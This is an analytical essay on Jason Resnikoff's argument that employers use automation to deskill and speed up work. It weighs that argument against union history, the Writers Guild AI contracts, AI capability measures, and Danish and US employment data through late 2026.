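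Resnikoff illustrates his fear with the United Packinghouse Workers of America. The union let meat companies "automate", which meant bringing in power tools, in exchange for somewhat better retirement benefits and the right to transfer between jobs. Workers who lost their jobs to the resulting speedup were told to retrain. The union's president later said that this prepared people to be "unemployed at a higher level of skill". The union disintegrated as the industry changed, and meatpacking still needs a great deal of labor, much of it now non-union. The example shows that retraining helps little when there are no jobs to follow it, though Resnikoff's brief account cannot show that refusing the power tools would have saved the union.

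West Coast dockworkers did better. Harry Bridges, who led the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, first resisted shipping containers and later embraced automation on the docks, according to the summary of Elzway's remarks posted by LAWCHA. Shipping companies bought out dockworkers' jobs with generous retirement benefits. A younger group, known as the B-men, did not qualify and went on doing especially punishing work.

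Resnikoff treats this deal as a rare exception, but it complicates his advice. He writes that unions have suffered when they took their employers' technological claims as fact. The longshore union accepted that containers would eliminate jobs and made the companies pay for the loss. If it had dismissed the prediction, its members might have lost their jobs and received no pensions.

### The Writers Guild contracts

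Resnikoff's best modern example is the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers and struck for 148 days in 2023. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that writers feared studios would generate scripts with AI and hire people only to revise them, which pays much less. Resnikoff expects the same kind of deskilling elsewhere. Lossin and Resnikoff go too far when they say that writers did not worry about outright replacement. Mike Schur, the creator of *The Good Place* and a member of the Guild's bargaining committee, thought the studios might say "we don't need you" before the next contract talks in 2026.

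By Resnikoff's account, the Guild initially set out to reject language models completely. The terms it won instead appear in the Writers Guild of America's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members:

- AI does not count as a writer. A studio that hands someone an AI-generated screenplay must treat that person as its first writer and cannot pay only a rewrite fee.
- A studio cannot require a writer to use AI. Writers may choose to use it if the studio consents.
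- A studio must tell a writer when material it provides contains AI-generated text.
- The Guild reserves the right to argue that the contract or other law prohibits training AI on writers' work.

The rule on rewrite fees directly addresses the fear that studios will split the writing job. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original screenplay and $30,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, it could save $70,000 by having a machine write the draft for free and paying a writer only to rewrite it. The rule requires the studio to pay the writer $100,000 anyway, which removes most of the reason to split the job.

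Resnikoff's verdicts on the contract vary. With Lossin he credits writers with "a significant amount of control", while in *New Labor Forum* he says the gains are limited to credits and pay. He told Checa the result was a "half measure", which seems right, because the ban on compulsory use goes beyond credits and pay, but writers did not win a veto over everything a studio does with AI. Elzway found the language of "workers' control" in the contract surprisingly strong, but was not a neutral judge, having consulted for the Guild during the strike and negotiations.

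The Guild reached its next contract without a strike. On April 24, 2026, 90 percent of the members who voted approved it, the Associated Press (2026) reported. It runs for four years instead of the usual three, until May 2030. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, the contract keeps all the 2023 protections and adds one on training. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the Guild in writing, and the Guild can ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers. The provision does not give the Guild power to block the license, and it does not guarantee payment.

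The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the Guild's early summary fairly light on AI. The union's main concern was its health fund, which rising medical costs and a shrinking industry had strained. The companies agreed to $280 million in new contributions. The contract also raises the minimum for a "page-one" rewrite, in which a writer replaces nearly all of an existing script, to $57,500 for a high-budget film, which makes these rewrites more expensive whether a person or AI wrote the earlier draft.

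These terms protect the writers whom studios hire, but they do not set how many writers a studio must hire to draft its films. In its summary, the Guild says that the industry's contraction has already reduced the number of jobs, but it does not blame AI. According to the Guild's magazine, *Written By*, studios were already giving more work to fewer writers before the 2023 talks. Besides bargaining, the Guild joined briefs in October 2026 supporting the *New York Times* in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI, and it has endorsed bills that would require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use. Its experience supports Resnikoff's later view that workers need both unions and the state.

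Actors have used the same approach. Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that more than 90 percent of voters approved a deal in June that union leaders say protects actors against synthetic performers. About 19 percent of eligible members voted.

Other workers may find the Guild's success hard to copy. Resnikoff told Checa that the writers benefited from unsympathetic opponents and a craft that people wanted to protect, at a time when AI did not yet look inevitable. Lossin and Resnikoff acknowledge that most workers cannot negotiate with their employers over machines.

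### Deciding what to ask for

Resnikoff suggests a thought experiment for workers who don't know what to demand, so that they can settle on a goal before a software company suggests one. They imagine that technology stopped changing today and ask how they would organize their jobs, their lives and their politics. Some people might find that they needed a new machine, but he expects most to say something like "I'd want to control my time".

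Resnikoff uses housework to show that the choice of machine depends on how people organize the work. Around 1900, some thinkers asked why each household still did its own housework when industry had already centralized cloth making. They imagined collective childcare and communal spaces. Household appliances instead often created new kinds of work, as the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan showed in *More Work for Mother*. A nursing team might use the exercise to decide how much time it wants with each patient, then judge whether a note-taking program would provide that time. The exercise helps people decide what to demand, but it doesn't give them more power to win it.

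Resnikoff thinks workers can build that power by organizing along supply chains. Amazon runs a network of warehouses, delivery hubs, data centers and subcontractors, so it can send work elsewhere if a single site unionizes. He cites Quebec, where workers organized a warehouse and Amazon shut it down, though the company denied that the union was the reason. He wants unions to map how work passes through the network and organize workers at many points in it. For AI, the map would also show where companies generate and process data, so it would include the data labelers in Kenya and Venezuela.

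Resnikoff admits that this is much harder than organizing one workplace. Workers along the chain live under different labor laws, and a labeler in Caracas who earns a few dollars a day is less able to afford a strike than a screenwriter in Los Angeles. The strategy also works only while the network depends on their labor. If Amazon replaces a warehouse's workers with robots, those workers can no longer stop the packages by walking out, so a union that wants a veto over the robots has to win it before they arrive.

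## Does the evidence up to late 2026 support Resnikoff?

Resnikoff's forecast combines a view of what AI can do with a view of how employers will use it. His descriptions of the technology now look inaccurate. So far, he has been right to doubt that AI would soon put most people out of work, although young people entering office jobs have fared worse than one would expect from his theory.

### What the systems can do

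In their February 2024 article for *The Nation*, Lossin and Resnikoff wrote that AI knows things only as "a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5", so nobody can count on it to learn as a person would. They called a then-recent public meltdown of ChatGPT "a hard limit in AI's capability" rather than a glitch. In November 2025 Resnikoff still described large language models to Checa as "narrow tools", useful but not revolutionary in the way people like Elon Musk suggest.

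The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

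These results have made all three statements out of date. A calculator follows a procedure that somebody programmed, and nobody had a procedure for proving the Riemann hypothesis. Hidden workers could not have supplied the proof, because no mathematician had one. "Narrow" is also wrong, because people use Claude for tasks in hundreds of occupations as well as for mathematics.

Lossin and Resnikoff's point that AI does not "move" or "evolve" on its own has held up better, since Alpöge guided the early approach to the proof and a company decided to pay for the work. METR's horizons also leave out much of an ordinary job, in which many tasks have no checkable answer and failing half the time would be unacceptable. But Resnikoff conceded to WorkingNation that AI might do "the whole job" of a programmer or screenwriter, and a tool that might do that isn't narrow.

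### Pay and hours in Denmark

Employers may not hand a task to a machine just because it can do it. The most detailed evidence on what employers have done comes from Denmark, where firms can hire and fire about as easily as in the United States. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect first, including accountants, journalists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest round, in late 2024. The study linked their answers to official monthly records, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

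By December 2024 the two groups' earnings and hours had not diverged. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent, and even people who used chatbots every day showed no change. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saved at 3 percent, which helps explain why earnings and hours changed so little.

The finding counts against rapid job loss, but it also shows no sign of worsening pay. Workers whose employers encouraged chatbots reported more time saved and more job satisfaction than other users did. The best support for Resnikoff is that 85 percent of users said they spent the saved time on other work tasks. Their pay did not rise, so employers got more output for the same money. This is literally speedup, but it may not have felt that way to workers. Someone who saves an hour on drafting letters and spends it on another task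 may be working no harder, and official records would not show whether they were, because they count hours rather than effort.

Some of the extra work involved tasks that had not existed before, such as checking the software's output. About 17 percent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on such tasks, compared with 8 percent of users elsewhere. A few users moved into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may have given these users access to expertise they lacked. That explanation is closer to Autor's hope than to Resnikoff's fear, but people who change occupations may also differ in other ways from those who stay.

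These records are now two years old. METR's time horizon was only about an hour in March 2025, so the study covers an economy that had chatbots but not yet software that could do a task that takes a person several days.

### Young workers in the United States

American data cover a later period and show a change among beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month through June 2026. (Brynjolfsson also worked on the call-center study.) They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers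 in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The shortfall is often misreported. A caption in Jacobin's excerpt from Lovely's book says that employment of young workers in the most exposed fields "fell 16 percent in just over a year". The Stanford study's 16 percent figure was a decline relative to less exposed work from late 2022 to September 2025, adjusted for changes at each firm. The current version of the study makes the comparison without that adjustment and reports 15 percent for July 2025 and 19 percent for June 2026.

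Resnikoff is right about total employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide displacement. Employment at the firms in their sample grew by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But the changes within that total are nearly the reverse of deskilling. An employer who used AI to split up skilled jobs would need fewer experienced people and more cheap beginners, as offices did when they replaced clerks with key-punch operators. These firms kept their experienced staff and hired fewer beginners, so the problem for graduates who cannot get a first job is the number of jobs rather than their quality. Base pay barely changed, and the pattern broadly remains when the study takes outsourcing into account.

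How much AI contributed to this is disputed, partly because exposed jobs are mostly jobs for graduates, and the market for graduates may have weakened for other reasons. In the study, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who have been to college shrinks the gap to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves a gap of 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The adjustment for education may go too far, because if AI is best at what colleges teach, it also removes part of AI's effect. The study also finds a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree.

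The data have two other problems. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had already moved apart at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although the gap had returned to roughly its earlier level by November 2022. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and shows a bigger gap than national surveys do. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the Stanford team says that it describes patterns and does not estimate what AI caused. The timing does favor AI over interest rates as an explanation, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

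### The productivity test again

The national figures for November 2026 show a weak month for hiring but no mass unemployment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent, which Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) attributes to people leaving the labor force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year. The unemployment rate leaves out people who aren't looking for work, so it would not include a graduate who had given up. Still, widespread replacement by machines is hard to reconcile with a labor market that one economist quoted by Rainey considers "at or very near full employment". Spending on AI also helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs that month.

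Resnikoff's March 2023 essay for Jacobin took below-average productivity growth as evidence against rapid replacement of workers. Productivity growth looks stronger now. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, however, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the change over a full year.

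At 2.1 percent a year, output per hour takes about 33 years to double. By Tilly's figures, it grew faster than that in American manufacturing after 1947, and this did not end work. Resnikoff's test therefore still counts against rapid replacement, as it did in 2023, though less strongly. The test could not confirm rapid replacement, because speedup would also raise output per hour. It is also too coarse to detect a change confined to beginners in some occupations, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

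The pay data fit his broader argument better. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year to November while prices rose about 3.7 percent, so an average hour's pay bought slightly less even though workers produced more per hour. Inflation accounts for much of that, and one year is a short period, but workers as a group were not getting the gains from higher productivity.

### Promise and performance

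If firms are cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do, then the story about technology is itself reducing employment, as Resnikoff's theory would allow. A company that thinks software will handle junior tasks next year has a reason not to hire juniors now, and leaving a post empty is quieter than a layoff and easier to reverse. American firms have cut back in this way, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the gap among young workers to reduced hiring. Among young people, separations, which include layoffs and resignations, fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. They do cite one study, by Hyman and others, with suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed college-educated workers in California.

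The Danish records are consistent with the same explanation. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell there too, but Humlum and Vestergaard find that firms promoting chatbots did not drive the decline. At workplaces that did not promote them, only about 7 percent of workers used chatbots daily, so chatbots were probably not doing the missing juniors' work. Those firms may have been holding back in expectation of AI, or they may have stopped hiring for unrelated reasons. Competition could also explain the decline, since an accounting firm without chatbots could lose clients to a rival that has them and then hire fewer trainees. The comparison between firms doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

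Other evidence suggests that AI's performance also matters. The American shortfall kept growing between July 2025 and June 2026, when firms that had bet on AI too early might have been expected to start hiring again. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it for help with their own work. Hype alone is no longer a sufficient explanation, though the question remains open because employers acting only on expectations might have picked the same occupations.

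Executives have predicted far larger job losses than the employment data show so far. In mid-2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. According to Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, said in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Newport adds that some AI leaders, including Sam Altman, have begun to retreat from such predictions. Neither deadline has passed, since Amodei's runs to 2030 and Suleyman's to August 2027. Suleyman's forecast is also about tasks rather than jobs, so it could come true even if Amodei's does not. James Manyika of Google thinks it is much easier to automate a task than a job, according to Platformer's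 *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*.

Investors have a large stake in these forecasts. According to In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based largely on the earnings of knowledge workers worldwide. Two months before the listing, the company published three scenarios for the economy. The mildest resembles the growth the internet brought. In the most extreme, nearly one in five knowledge workers has no job by 2030, and labor's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. The article argues that the industry needs something close to the extreme case to repay its debts and recoup its spending. If so, AI companies have a financial reason both to predict job loss and to try to cause it.

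### The argument from history

Resnikoff told WorkingNation that precedent gives "no reason to think that all work will come to an end". The historical record supports him. Daniel Gross points out in the same feature that people have expected each wave of machinery to be the exception. Each time, most of them still had work afterward. Cheaper cars put carriage makers out of business but created work in filling stations, repair shops and tourism. New machines also spread slowly. The telephone company took decades to install automatic switchboards. One study that Gross cites found a shortage of horse-drawn wagon drivers because recruits avoided the trade before trucks had replaced them.

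Despite the computer age's reputation for upheaval, the economists David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers found that the American job market changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any other period since 1880. But they also think AI could prove as disruptive as steam power or electricity.

A good average can hide lasting losses for some workers, as it did for the telephone operators Gross studied, especially the older ones. Girls who were too young to work when the machines arrived suffered little, because they could prepare for other occupations. Gross concludes that technology harms established workers most and newcomers least.

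In the Stanford data, by contrast, experienced workers have kept their jobs and newcomers cannot get in. That is less cruel in one respect, since a 23-year-old has more time to change occupations than a 50-year-old operator. But newcomers in the telephone case escaped because they had other occupations to prepare for. An automatic switchboard could only connect calls, so a young woman who would once have become an operator could learn to type instead.

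The case against relying on precedent starts from that difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute continued employment and rising real wages in earlier waves to "the generality of human capability." People could do many things and each machine only a few, so when a machine took over one task, people moved to others, including new ones that the machine's success had created. If a system can learn most new tasks as quickly as a person can, a growing economy may still create new work, but employers will have no particular reason to give it to people. Lovely compares the result to musical chairs, with everyone's position depending on the wealth they hold when their labor stops being worth paying for.

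AI has not reached that point. Plumbing, wiring and nursing require manual work as well as knowledge, and the new tasks that appeared in Danish workplaces went to people. In addition, much of the evidence of AI's generality comes from mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer. Kathryn Anne Edwards, the labor economist Platformer interviewed, does not expect AI to create a class of permanently idle Americans.

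People might keep working even if AI could do nearly everything. As long as computing power was scarce, firms would use it where it earned the most and leave other tasks to people. But few employers would pay a bookkeeper $30 an hour for work that software did equally well for $2. There would be plenty of jobs, many of them bad, much as Resnikoff predicts, though the price of software would hold wages down even where managers didn't want to. A union could resist only by keeping the software out, and its members would still be at risk if customers moved to a firm that used it.

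Precedent is therefore good evidence that change will be slow and uneven, but weaker evidence about where it will stop. It applies to AI only to the extent that AI shares the limits of earlier machines. In *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, Resnikoff wrote that machine learning is "not categorically different from earlier forms of mechanization". That claim is harder to defend now that he can no longer plausibly compare a language model to a calculator.
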